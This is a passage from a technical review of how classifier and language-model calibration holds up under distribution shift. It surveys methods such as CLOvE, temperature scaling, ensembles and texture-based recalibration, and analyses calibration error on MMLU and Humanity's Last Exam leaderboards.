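Another approach is to train the model for shift, using labelled data from several domains such as hospitals or countries. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier that gives some patients a 0.9 probability of illness. In one hospital 85% of these patients are ill, and in another 95%. With equal numbers from each, the classifier looks calibrated on the pooled data. The difference suggests that it relies on a feature whose relation to illness varies between hospitals, such as marks that technicians put on X-rays.

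Wald and colleagues therefore require calibration in every training domain $e$ separately:

$$P(Y=1\mid f(X)=c,\ E=e)=c$$

A model that meets this condition stays calibrated on any mixture of the training domains, because the average of frequencies that all equal $c$ is still $c$. If the sharp and dim photographs in the earlier example had been separate domains, a network that met the condition could not have given both a confidence of 0.8.

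Calibration on entirely new domains needs stronger assumptions. Wald and colleagues study linear classifiers with normally distributed features, some of which are unstable, meaning that their relation to the label differs in each domain. They prove that if there are more than twice as many training domains as unstable features, and the domains are varied enough, a classifier calibrated on all of them must ignore the unstable features. It then stays calibrated on every new domain of the same kind. The theorem also assumes that label frequencies are the same in every domain, which rules out label shift. They regard it more as motivation for their methods than as a full justification.

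Their main method, CLOvE, adds a kernel calibration error for each training domain to the training loss. They compared it with two corrections applied after training: a curve fitted to the pooled data, and a curve chosen to minimise the squared error in the worst domain. On Camelyon17, which tests tumour detection in tissue images from an unseen hospital, accuracy was 66.7% with standard training, 71.2% with either correction and 75.8% with CLOvE. An ordinary recalibration curve, which changes answers only by moving some outputs across the 0.5 threshold, therefore achieved about half of CLOvE's gain. On satellite images, CLOvE raised accuracy in the worst unseen region from 32.6% to 44.2%.

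These accuracy figures support the idea that calibration across domains discourages reliance on unstable features, but they don't measure how well calibrated the models were in the new hospital or region.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, present a method that needs neither target data nor multiple domains. They remove fine detail from some training images, assuming that shifts mostly affect such detail. A shift that changed shapes or class frequencies would not fit this assumption. Because removing detail can make a network underconfident on ordinary images, they also adjust any training step that would worsen its calibration on those images. They report a 40% lower calibration error on Camelyon17, measured with equal-count bins.

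### A few labelled examples from the target

Target labels remove the need to assume how the target relates to the source. Afrin and Shihab tested how much a small number of labels helps, using language models as judges. They gave each judge a question, a reference answer and another model's answer, and asked it for the probability that the other model's answer was correct. They used 40 questions from each of eight domains, including mathematics, reading comprehension, summarization and code. For each of eight judges, they recalibrated the probabilities on one domain and tested them on another, which gives $8\times8\times7=448$ transfers. In each target domain, they set aside 16 questions for methods that use target data and tested on the other 24.

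| Method | Labels used to fit it | Average change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Source | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt scaling | Source | −0.052 | 34% |
| Importance-weighted Platt scaling | Source | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling with label-shift correction | Source | +0.023 | 49% |
| Temperature scaling | Seven other domains | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 from the target | −0.171 | 9% |
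| Platt scaling | 16 from the target | −0.136 | 12% |

Sixteen labels were enough to fit a useful temperature, probably because temperature scaling has only one parameter to estimate. A temperature fitted on the seven other domains did almost as well on average but made calibration worse nearly twice as often.

The best recalibration method lowered the judges' average Brier score from 0.414 to about 0.243, only slightly better than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5. Recalibration removed most of the harm from overconfidence, but it could not make the judges much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only frontier model tested, started at 0.232. Platt scaling raised its score by 0.052 when fitted on the source and lowered it by the same amount when fitted on 16 target labels.

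Labels can also be used to check a model's calibration instead of correcting it. Afrin and Shihab built a test that flags a model as miscalibrated when its average confidence differs from its accuracy by more than sampling error would explain. With 16 labels it never detected a problem, and with 1,024 it caught only 13% of the harmful cases in simulations.

Comparing the share of correct answers in the source and the target is not a reliable substitute. Suppose a judge gives half the answers a probability of 0.25 and the other half 0.75. Half of the answers are correct whether those probabilities are right or the true frequencies are reversed, but in the reversed case the calibration error is 0.5. In the 448 transfers, the difference in this share between source and target correlated at only 0.25 with the effect of Platt scaling, and the confidence interval included zero. When a different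 model wrote the answers, the correlation fell to 0.09.

### Testing which assumption fails

A repair can fail because its assumption is false, its weights are poor, or there are too few data. To tell these causes apart, Afrin and Shihab used the judges' real scores to build artificial shifts of known types. The table gives the average Brier score on the target after Platt scaling.

| Type of shift | No shift correction | Estimated correction | Ideal correction |
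|---|---|---|---|
| Strong covariate shift | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Mild covariate shift | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Label shift | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.173 |
| Concept shift | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |
| Real change of domain | 0.362 | 0.362 | unknown |

In the test of strong covariate shift, the true frequencies followed a step function, which Platt scaling cannot fit, and the target distribution moved towards scores that were rare in the source. Estimated weights worked as well as the true ones, so the weighting code was sound. In the test of concept shift, the relation between score and correctness was reversed, and weighting made no difference, as expected from the theory.

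Weighting also made no difference when the domain really changed, this time because the weights were almost identical. The classifier that estimates them could usually separate source questions from target questions perfectly by their words. With no overlap, every source question looked about equally unlike the target. The effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24, which would normally be a good sign but here only reflected the nearly equal weights. Afrin and Shihab limit this conclusion to the word counts they used, since another description of the questions might reveal some overlap.

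The label-shift correction helped under artificial label shift but made scores worse across real domains, and Afrin and Shihab conclude that real changes of domain are not label shift. That is plausible for a move from mathematics to summarization, but their evidence from real domains is weaker. The artificial tests used 200 source examples, while the real transfers used 24, plus 16 unlabelled target scores for estimating the new label frequencies. The correction also needs calibrated source probabilities, which are hard to get from so few examples, so it might have failed even if the real changes had been label shift.

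## 2021 to 2026: calibration under shift in newer image models

The image networks that Guo and colleagues tested in 2017 were all convolutional, meaning they analyse an image by sliding small filters across it. Many newer classifiers use other designs, and most are pretrained on a very large collection of images before being fine-tuned on the task. If these newer models stay calibrated under shift, the repairs described in the previous section are less necessary.

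### Comparing families of models

Minderer and colleagues published calibration measurements for 180 models from 16 families. Their main comparison covers seven families:

| Family | Design | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Convolutional, from 2012 | None |
| BiT | Convolutional (ResNet) | Labelled images |
| ResNeXt-WSL | Convolutional | Social media images, with hashtags as labels |
| SimCLR | Convolutional (ResNet) | Images without labels |
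| ViT | Transformer, which treats an image as a sequence of patches | Labelled images |
| MLP-Mixer | Simple fully connected layers | Labelled images |
| CLIP | Convolutional or transformer | Images paired with text |

All of these models except CLIP were trained on ImageNet. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with the names of the classes. Minderer and colleagues measured ECE with 100 equal-count bins on ordinary ImageNet images and on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. They tested each model with and without a temperature fitted on ordinary images.

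On ordinary images, several recent model families were both accurate and well calibrated. One large ViT had a classification error of 11.8% and an ECE of 1.7%, compared with 22.3% and 5.5% for Guo and colleagues' ResNet-152 before temperature scaling. Greater accuracy therefore doesn't have to bring greater overconfidence, although the 2017 results had suggested that it did.

A weaker form of the old pattern remained within most model families, where more accurate models tended to have higher ECE. A smaller ViT had a higher classification error (19.4%) but a lower ECE (1.0%) than the large one. However, Minderer and colleagues found that among BiT models, ECE after temperature scaling could either rise or fall as classification error increased, depending on the number of bins. With many small bins, less accurate models look worse calibrated because their ECE estimates have a higher noise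 floor.

More pretraining data improved accuracy but made little difference to calibration on ordinary images. After temperature scaling, a small BiT model pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images had an ECE of 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85%, respectively. A larger BiT model had an ECE of 2.72%, 3.11% and 2.36%. Since neither model size nor pretraining data explained why ViT was better calibrated than BiT at the same accuracy, Minderer and colleagues concluded that architecture probably matters, and speculated that avoiding convolutions helps.

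### Model size under shift

On ImageNet-C, calibration error and classification error both rose with corruption severity, but ECE rose more slowly for ViT and MLP-Mixer than for the other model families. Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on ordinary images but better calibrated on severely corrupted ones. This pattern was clearest after temperature scaling.

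The models with the best combinations of accuracy and calibration on ImageNet also had the best combinations on the other shifted sets. Ovadia and colleagues had found that results on ordinary data were a poor guide to how well different calibration methods would work under shift, but such results seem to be a better guide when comparing whole model families.

Across the shifted sets, more accurate models also tended to be better calibrated. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a network that misclassifies 10% of images can be overconfident by at most 10 percentage points on average, while one that misclassifies 60% can be overconfident by up to 60. Larger models may therefore have a lower ECE under shift partly because they make fewer mistakes, rather than because their confidence is a better guide to which predictions might be wrong.

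Minderer and colleagues also asked whether accuracy or calibration matters more to someone who can decline to use a model's least confident answers. They compared two BiT models, one with a classification error 8 percentage points lower and the other with an ECE 0.9 points lower. The more accurate model had the lower total cost even when the user declined up to 70% of the answers. But the comparison fixes the share of answers declined, so confidence matters only for ranking the answers, and uniform overconfidence does not change the total cost. Calibration matters more to someone who acts on the stated probability.

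### Underconfident models that improve under shift

One family in an additional comparison, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, had a lower ECE on corrupted images than on ordinary ones. Minderer and colleagues attributed this to the family's underconfidence on ordinary images, which offset the usual drift towards overconfidence on corrupted ones. The same probably happened with Mixup. EfficientNet-NoisyStudent was the only family trained with label smoothing, which lowers the target for the true class slightly, from 1 to about 0.9 with 10% smoothing and 1,000 classes.

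To check the explanation, they trained networks with different amounts of smoothing. Without temperature scaling, some smoothing gave the lowest ECE, and the best amount depended on the severity of the corruption. After temperature scaling, the network trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every severity.

In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found the same pattern in several newer models. They compared three recent networks (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones (ResNet, ViT and Swin Transformer) on ImageNet and 97 shifted versions of it: ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, and 19 kinds of corruption at five severities each. They measured ECE with 15 equal-count bins.

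The recent networks were more accurate on ordinary images but had a higher ECE, because they were underconfident. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4%, and ViT had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 3.8%. As corruptions became more severe, ECE rose for the older networks and fell for the recent ones. ECE on ImageNetV2 was 1.6 to 5.1 percentage points higher than on ordinary images for the older networks, and 2.2 to 3.7 points lower for the recent ones.

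Temperature scaling removes most of the conflict that Hekler and colleagues report between their results and those of Minderer and colleagues. It lowered ConvNeXt's ECE to 1.6% and ViT's to 2.1%, so ConvNeXt, the more accurate network, was also better calibrated. Before scaling, ConvNeXt's ECE was high mostly because the network was generally underconfident, which a single temperature value can correct.

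### When recalibration does harm

Correcting underconfidence on ordinary images can make a network overconfident under shift. Suppose a network's average confidence is 0.77 on ordinary images, where its accuracy is 0.86, and 0.56 on badly corrupted images, where its accuracy is 0.55. A temperature below 1 that raises average confidence on ordinary images to 0.86 might also raise it to 0.66 on the corrupted ones. The gap between confidence and accuracy on the corrupted images would then grow from 1 percentage point to 11.

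Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 1.8 percentage points at the fourth level of corruption and by 3.4 points at the fifth. The three more flexible corrections they tried also worsened calibration at both levels. For ConvNeXt, recalibration helped on ImageNetV2 but raised ECE on ImageNet-A. ResNet and ViT generally benefited on both sets, presumably because they were overconfident before recalibration.

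Under severe shift, the recent networks had a lower ECE than the older ones, even after a correction that made their calibration worse. Hekler and colleagues recommend ConvNeXt with temperature scaling for practical use, but their ImageNet-A result suggests that this advice suits mild shifts better than severe ones.

*TrustMix* (2026) introduces a correction that also uses only ordinary data. At the highest severity of corruption, it had the lowest or joint-lowest ECE with two networks on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Its negative log-likelihood was less consistent, and some other corrections did better, so the lower ECE did not always come with better probabilities overall.

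### Eight tasks with natural shifts

Most of these results come from ImageNet and artificial corruptions. Roschewitz and colleagues studied natural shifts on eight tasks. Four used medical images from different scanners, hospitals or patient groups. The others used wildlife photographs from new locations, new subtypes of familiar animals and objects, and drawings of things the model had learned from photographs. The researchers measured ECE and the Brier score for models trained from scratch and for models fine-tuned from large pretrained ones such as CLIP.

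They compared ordinary training with label smoothing, entropy regularisation (a penalty on very confident predictions), a combination of the two, and focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the model already classifies confidently. Before recalibration, the combination had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks among models trained from scratch. On the two tasks with new subtypes, its ECE was half that of ordinary training. After recalibration, none of these methods was consistently better than ordinary training. This agrees with Minderer and colleagues' finding that label smoothing mostly shifts average confidence.

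Adding texture photographs to the recalibration data worked better than changing the training loss. Roschewitz and colleagues used about one texture image for every ten ordinary images and gave each texture image a target of equal probabilities for all classes. When both used textures, temperature scaling did at least as well under shift as a more complex correction designed for shift, so the textures seem to have mattered more than the choice of method.

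On five of the eight tasks, better calibration under shift came with worse calibration on familiar data. With temperature scaling, this happens because the textures raise the fitted temperature, and the same temperature applies to every image, so confidence falls on familiar images too. Using such a correction assumes that most of the model's inputs will be shifted.

Ensembles partly avoid this problem. If one network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the averages are 0.55 and 0.45. The ensemble's confidence is 0.55, although its members' confidences average 0.85. When the networks agree on the class, the ensemble's confidence equals the average of its members' confidences. Networks tend to disagree more on unfamiliar images, so averaging lowers confidence most where accuracy has probably fallen.

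In the experiments, ensembles of three networks were better calibrated than single networks on both familiar and shifted data. Recalibrating the members before averaging gave a lower ECE under shift than recalibrating the finished ensemble, though the second method often did better on familiar data. Ensembles did better without textures, perhaps because adding textures lowered their confidence too much.

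### New subtypes of known classes

A network may become less confident on a corrupted image because the image looks unusual. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, studied a shift without this cue. They trained networks to recognise broad categories from some subtypes and tested them on others, such as dog breeds missing from the training data. The test images were clear and still belonged to categories the networks had learned.

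The table shows their results for 25 broad categories from ImageNet, in percent. All five networks trained from scratch.

| Network | Accuracy, seen / unseen | Confidence, seen / unseen | ECE, seen / unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 80.7 / 51.3 | 82.8 / 72.7 | 2.1 / 21.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 90.0 / 60.0 | 92.6 / 81.2 | 2.6 / 21.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 91.0 / 60.7 | 93.4 / 82.3 | 2.5 / 21.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 84.1 / 50.1 | 92.5 / 83.9 | 8.4 / 33.8 |
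| ConvNeXt-T | 91.3 / 61.3 | 95.4 / 86.7 | 4.1 / 25.4 |

On unseen subtypes, accuracy fell by about 30 percentage points, but confidence fell by only 9 to 11. To compare this with corruption, Su and colleagues applied the ImageNet-C corruptions to images of seen subtypes, at severities that lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by the same amount. Averaged over four datasets, the network's confidence fell by 17.3 points under corruption and by 9.9 points on unseen subtypes. Tests on corrupted images can therefore underestimate how overconfident a network will be when the change is less visible.

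Temperature scaling fitted on seen subtypes reduced the difference in ECE but did not remove it. On three of the four datasets, confidence also became clearly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, which rescaling cannot fix.

### Design, size and pretraining

The results for ConvNeXt show how much calibration depends on training. The ConvNeXt that Hekler and colleagues tested was underconfident on ordinary images, while the smaller one that Su and colleagues trained from scratch was overconfident on familiar subtypes. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (2022) reports an ECE of 2.9%, against Hekler and colleagues' 9.4%, for a ConvNeXt of the same size and nearly the same accuracy (85.5% against 86.2%). The type of bins can't explain this difference, since the 2022 paper's ECE was 2.8% with equal-count bins. The two networks probably differed in their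 training or in how the researchers ran them.

The evidence that transformers are better calibrated is similarly mixed. ViT did very well in the comparison by Minderer and colleagues, where it had extensive pretraining, but was the worst calibrated of the five networks in the table above. In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, ViT models had the lowest calibration error on ordinary ImageNet images but did worse under shift than ConvNeXt and Swin Transformer. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic found that the choice of metric can matter too. A ViT was better calibrated than a ResNet at every brightness level by their conditional measure, but the better network varied with brightness by an earlier kernel-based error.

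Results on ImageNet also don't carry over reliably to medical images. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned four networks on breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin lesions and retinal scans. The convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated on all four tasks than the transformers, ViT and BEiT. When they corrupted the skin images, ECE rose with classification error for every network, including the more recent ConvNeXt and BEiT. They concluded that the recent networks' robustness on ImageNet came from their training, especially pretraining on similar images, rather than their design.

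The studies made different comparisons of pretraining, so their results do not necessarily conflict. Minderer and colleagues compared smaller and larger amounts of pretraining and found little effect on calibration for ordinary ImageNet images. Roschewitz and colleagues compared pretrained models with models trained from scratch, often on much smaller datasets. The pretrained models were better calibrated on both familiar and shifted data, whichever correction was used. Su and colleagues also found that pretraining reduced, but did not eliminate, overconfidence on unseen subtypes.

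Pretraining may also change how size affects calibration. Among the models that Roschewitz and colleagues trained from scratch, larger ones tended to be worse calibrated. A ViT that started from a pretrained model was better calibrated than one of the same size trained from scratch, so size alone can't explain the advantage of pretrained models. Even with pretraining, larger models are not always better calibrated under shift. In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, the extra-large ConvNeXt was more accurate than the base model on all four shifted test sets, but its ECE was lower on only one of them (7.5% versus 8.3%). On another, its ECE was higher (11.2% versus 8.9%).

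### Satellite images under cloud, noise and blur

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested whether pretraining on images from the same field as the task keeps a model calibrated. They compared 16 encoders, which turn images into lists of numbers. Eight were pretrained on satellite or aerial images, seven on everyday photographs, and one had random filters. They left each encoder unchanged and trained a linear classifier on its output for each of four satellite-image tasks.

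They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five severities. The table gives the average ECE of each group in percent:

| Test images | Satellite pretraining | General pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Cloud, severity 3 | 40 | 24 |
| Cloud, severity 5 | 56 | 39 |
| Sensor noise, severity 3 | 69 | 43 |
| Motion blur, severity 3 | 17 | 7 |

The two groups had almost the same accuracy and calibration on clean images, but the satellite group had the higher ECE at every severity of every corruption. Nearly all the calibration errors were toward overconfidence. Cloud at severity 3 reduced average accuracy across all 16 encoders from 84% to 34%.

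Temperature scaling barely changed the satellite group's ECE at that severity (0.400 before and 0.403 after) and raised the general group's from 0.241 to 0.251. Lehmann and colleagues had fitted each temperature on 400 clean images, where there was little miscalibration to correct.

The effects on individual models were larger than the averages, in both directions. Prithvi, a satellite encoder, and Swin-Tiny, a general one, had nearly the same ECE on clean images (6.2% and 6.4%). Under cloud at severity 3, Prithvi's ECE was 59% and Swin-Tiny's was 9%. Temperature scaling lowered Prithvi's ECE by 6.6 percentage points and raised Swin-Tiny's by 6.9, probably because Prithvi was overconfident on clean images and Swin-Tiny was underconfident. ECE doesn't distinguish between overconfidence and underconfidence.

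Clean results were also a poor guide to which encoder would be best calibrated under shift. The rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation) between ECE on clean images and ECE under cloud at severity 3 was 0.07, compared with 0.39 for accuracy. This seems to conflict with the results of Minderer and colleagues, but their models ranged from AlexNet to the largest ViT. The 16 encoders here all had a clean ECE between 2.0% and 6.4%, and three of the four test sets had only about 1,000 images, so chance probably determined part of the clean ranking. The ECE rankings at severities 3 and 5 agreed much better, with a correlation of 0.72.

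Two other methods helped only partly. Ensembles of five linear classifiers reduced ECE for most encoders at severity 3 but left it high. The classifiers in each ensemble shared an encoder, so they probably disagreed less than separately trained networks would. A Gaussian-process classifier, which estimates its own uncertainty, roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 3.6% to 10.8%. Roschewitz and colleagues found the same kind of trade-off.

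Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the satellite encoders respond too little to corruption. On a similarity scale where 1 means the overall pattern of outputs is unchanged, the satellite encoders averaged about 0.82 under corruption, against 0.61 for the general encoders. If the outputs barely change, the classifier's confidence is unlikely to fall much. The evidence is only a correlation, and the outputs of one satellite encoder, Panopticon, changed little even though it made the fewest confident mistakes on strongly affected images. The groups also differed in design, size and training methods, so the experiment doesn't show that satellite pretraining itself caused the overconfidence.

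## 2020 to 2026: calibration error in tests of language models

An image classifier outputs a probability for each class, and its confidence is the largest of them. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so researchers first have to decide what counts as its confidence in an answer. They mostly use one of these:

- **Answer probability.** Before writing each token, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read off the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" and take the largest.
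- **Stated confidence.** The prompt asks the model to write a percentage next to its answer.
- **Agreement.** Researchers ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the model's output, and use the share of responses that give the most common answer.

Different measures of a language model's confidence can give very different values for the same question. Suppose a model works through an arithmetic problem ten times and answers 46 six times and 23 four times. Measured by agreement between attempts, the confidence in 46 is 0.6. But once the written working has led to 46, the probability of "46" as the next token may be 0.99, because that probability is conditional on the working. The model might also write "90%" after its answer. Only a comparison with many labelled answers can show which measure is best calibrated.

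Answer probabilities are hard to use when an answer can take many forms, since "Paris" and "It is Paris" divide the probability between them. Agreement between repeated answers can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time, and measuring it takes a lot of computation. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini*, note that repeated sampling gave better calibration than stated confidence on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but would take 100 times the computation on hard reasoning problems. Stated confidence takes little computation and works with any model that can follow instructions, but it depends on the wording of the prompt.

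### MMLU

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, introduced MMLU, a test of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law. The prompt named the subject, gave the question and its four options, and ended with "Answer:". They took the option letter with the highest probability as the model's answer. The "few-shot" version included up to five solved examples before the question, and the "zero-shot" version included none.

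OpenAI's largest GPT-3 model answered 37.7% of the questions correctly without examples and 43.9% with them. Hendrycks and colleagues compared the model's average confidence with its accuracy in each subject. The two differed by up to 24 percentage points without examples and up to 14 with them. Their correlation across subjects was 0.63 without examples and 0.81 with them. Hendrycks and colleagues also reported the RMS calibration error for some subjects, such as 19.4% for elementary mathematics without examples.

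Chance could explain some of the 14-point gap. Some subjects have only 100 test questions, so their measured accuracy has a standard error of about 5 points. If all 57 subjects had only 100 questions, the largest gap for a calibrated model would typically be about 12 points. Most subjects have more, so chance probably explains less than that, and it is unlikely to explain a gap of 24 points.

Some confident mistakes had a factual basis. When asked how many chromosomes human somatic cells contain, GPT-3 answered 23 with 97.5% confidence. The correct answer is 46, but 23 is the number of pairs.

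### Why a confident model must score badly on a hard test

A comparison of average confidence with overall accuracy, like the one for MMLU subjects, puts a lower limit on the calibration error. Let $w_i$ be the share of answers in bin $i$, and let $g_i$ be the average confidence in that bin minus its accuracy. Then

$$\Big|\sum_i w_i\,g_i\Big|\;\le\;\sum_i w_i\,|g_i|\;\le\;\sqrt{\sum_i w_i\,g_i^2}$$

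The left-hand side is the overall gap between average confidence and accuracy, which is the same for any choice of bins. The middle is the ECE, and the right-hand side is the RMS error. The ECE equals the overall gap if the model errs in the same direction in every bin. The RMS error equals the overall gap only if the gap is the same in every bin, because the squared RMS error is the squared overall gap plus the variance of the $g_i$.

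A model that is right 8% of the time can have an RMS calibration error of 10% or less only if its average confidence is at most 18%. If its average confidence is 90%, its RMS calibration error is at least 82%, even if it is always more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

If a model's stated confidence is always 100%, its calibration error is one minus its accuracy. If its accuracy rises from 8% to 50%, its calibration error falls from 92% to 50% without any change in its confidence.

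### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presented a much harder test, built by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. The final version has 2,500 questions, 24% of them multiple choice, from nearly 1,000 experts. A question could be included only if several leading models failed on it, which raises measured overconfidence for the same reason as in ImageNet-A.

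Models tested on *Humanity's Last Exam* are prompted to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. Another model, o3-mini, then extracts the answer and the confidence and compares the answer with the reference answer. If a response contains no confidence, the evaluation records a confidence of 100%. Scale Labs' leaderboard for the test computes the RMS calibration error with the default settings of Hendrycks's code, which put 100 answers in each bin and so give 25 bins for the full test. In the 2025 paper, GPT-4o had an accuracy of 2.7% and an RMS calibration error of 89%, and o1 had 8.0% and 83%.

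Han and colleagues also published the average confidence of four OpenAI models. As a baseline, they gave each model's answers random confidence values between 0 and 100. The gap is in percentage points, and all other values are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap | Reported RMS error | RMS error, random confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0 | 93 | 85.0 | 83 | 45 |
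| o3-mini (text questions only) | 13.4 | 96 | 82.6 | 80 | 42 |
| o4-mini | 18.1 | 77 | 58.9 | 57 | 39 |
| o3 | 20.3 | 55 | 34.7 | 34 | 36 |

For the first three models, the gap is two or three points larger than the reported RMS error, which is impossible if every answer is in a bin. The likely cause is the fault described earlier, in which a calibration function based on Hendrycks's code leaves out the last bin. Omitting one bin of 25 would turn a constant gap of 85 points into an RMS error of $85\times\sqrt{0.96}\approx83$, as reported for o1. The effect could be larger for o3 because its confidence is spread over the whole scale and the omitted answers are its most confident ones. If the gap for those answers is 70 points, including them would raise o3's error from 34% to about 37%.

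Three of the models did much worse than the random baseline, and o3 did about as well as the baseline. Han and colleagues saw no strong relation between confidence and accuracy in any of the calibration curves. o3's low error therefore came mainly from stating lower confidence, and its confidence was little help in identifying which answers were right.

They then tested the models on GSM8k, a set of simple mathematics problems that all four answered with about 96% to 97% accuracy. o3's average confidence was only 84%, and its RMS error was 24%, compared with 3% or 4% for the others. Like the networks trained with Mixup, o3 was underconfident on easy material, and this tendency helped its score on hard material. When they also asked o3 to explain its confidence score, it never did, but the change in wording raised its average confidence to 90% and reduced its RMS error to 9%, while its accuracy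 stayed the same.

Wrong answer keys can make models look overconfident too. Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the reference answers. If all of those answers were wrong, a model that solved every question and always stated 100% confidence would have a calibration error of about 15%. This matters little for a model with an error of 83%, but it could account for much of the error of a highly accurate one. *HLE-Verified* (2026) revises faulty questions and measures the accuracy and calibration error of eight models on both versions. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes Yue and Vance's check of 5,406 MMLU questions using 12 models. The 63 faulty keys are 1.2% of the total, although a check that starts from disagreements can miss some.

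### Whether calibration has improved

Accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam has risen greatly since the 2025 paper, in which o1 scored 8.0%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. Calibration errors have also fallen. The table compares Scale's results for named models, including those from February and May 2026, with the calibration error of a hypothetical model that has the same accuracy but always states 100% confidence.

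| Model | Accuracy | RMS error | RMS error if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7 | 89 | 97 |
| o1 | 8.0 | 83 | 92 |
| o3 | 20.3 | 34 | 80 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 76 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6 | 49 | 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4 | 46 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 64 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6 | 50 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 54 |

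Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has a far lower calibration error than GPT-4o, but its error is even closer to that of a model that is always certain. The improvement comes almost entirely from higher accuracy. GPT-5.4 Pro is nearly as accurate as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and has a calibration error 13 points lower, so its confidence must be lower or better matched to its accuracy.

The pattern is similar on the full leaderboard in late 2026. The 22 models with an accuracy below 10% have a median RMS error of 81%, and the 11 models with an accuracy above 30% and a reported error have a median of 47%. Adding a model's accuracy to its RMS error gives a rough upper limit on its average confidence. The median of this sum is 88% in the less accurate group and 83% in the more accurate one. For the typical model, then, higher accuracy with almost unchanged confidence would account for most of the fall in calibration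 error.

The leading models don't show steady progress in calibration either. The model at the top of Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard in August 2025 had an accuracy of 25.3% and a calibration error of 50%. A model with the same accuracy that was always certain of its answers would have had an error of 75%. The leader in late 2026 had an accuracy of 54.8% and an error of 39%, compared with 45% for an always-certain model. The newer leader's error is lower, but it is only about 6 points below that of an always-certain model, while the earlier leader's was about 25 points below.

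One model on the late 2026 list stands out, with an accuracy of 46.5% and a calibration error of only 20%. Its higher accuracy can't explain the low error, because a model with the same accuracy that was always certain would have an error of about 53%. But if it always reported 66% confidence, its error would also be about 20%, so the figure doesn't show that the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

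Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) will become less informative about overconfidence as accuracy rises. On HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from September 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 has an accuracy of 80.2%. At that accuracy, even a model that always claimed 100% confidence would have an RMS calibration error of only about 20%, as low as the best on Scale's list. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether Fable 5.2 is better calibrated than earlier models. A calibration error for HLE-Diamond would need to be reported with the model's average confidence. The dashboard introduced in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* includes miscalibration on HLE in its Risk Index, so a model's risk score can improve just because the model answers more questions correctly.

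*ConfidenceBench* (2026) avoids part of this problem by scoring stated confidence with the Brier score, although that score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. It tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. The most accurate model did not have the best score, and several reasonably accurate models scored worse than random guessing with suitably low confidence would have. Larger models and more reasoning generally improved scores, but newer models were not always better. Two models beat the human tester, but one person is weak evidence for how models compare with humans.

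Other benchmarks have adopted the RMS formula with smaller bins. *AssertBench* (2025) uses 50 answers per bin, and *TCSAlgBench* (2026), which tests proofs in theoretical computer science, uses 40. For a calibrated model with 50% accuracy, the noise floor is 7.1% with bins of 50 and 7.9% with bins of 40, compared with 5% with bins of 100. *TCSAlgBench* has 398 tasks and uses the same released code as Humanity's Last Exam. If that code omits the last bin, it could leave out up to 78 of the most confident answers, about a fifth of the data.

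### What happens after pretraining

Developers pretrain a language model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The pretraining loss is the negative log-likelihood, a proper score, so the model's answer probabilities naturally tend to be calibrated when the test resembles the training text. Later stages train the model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer or that a checker accepts. These goals don't directly reward accurate probabilities.

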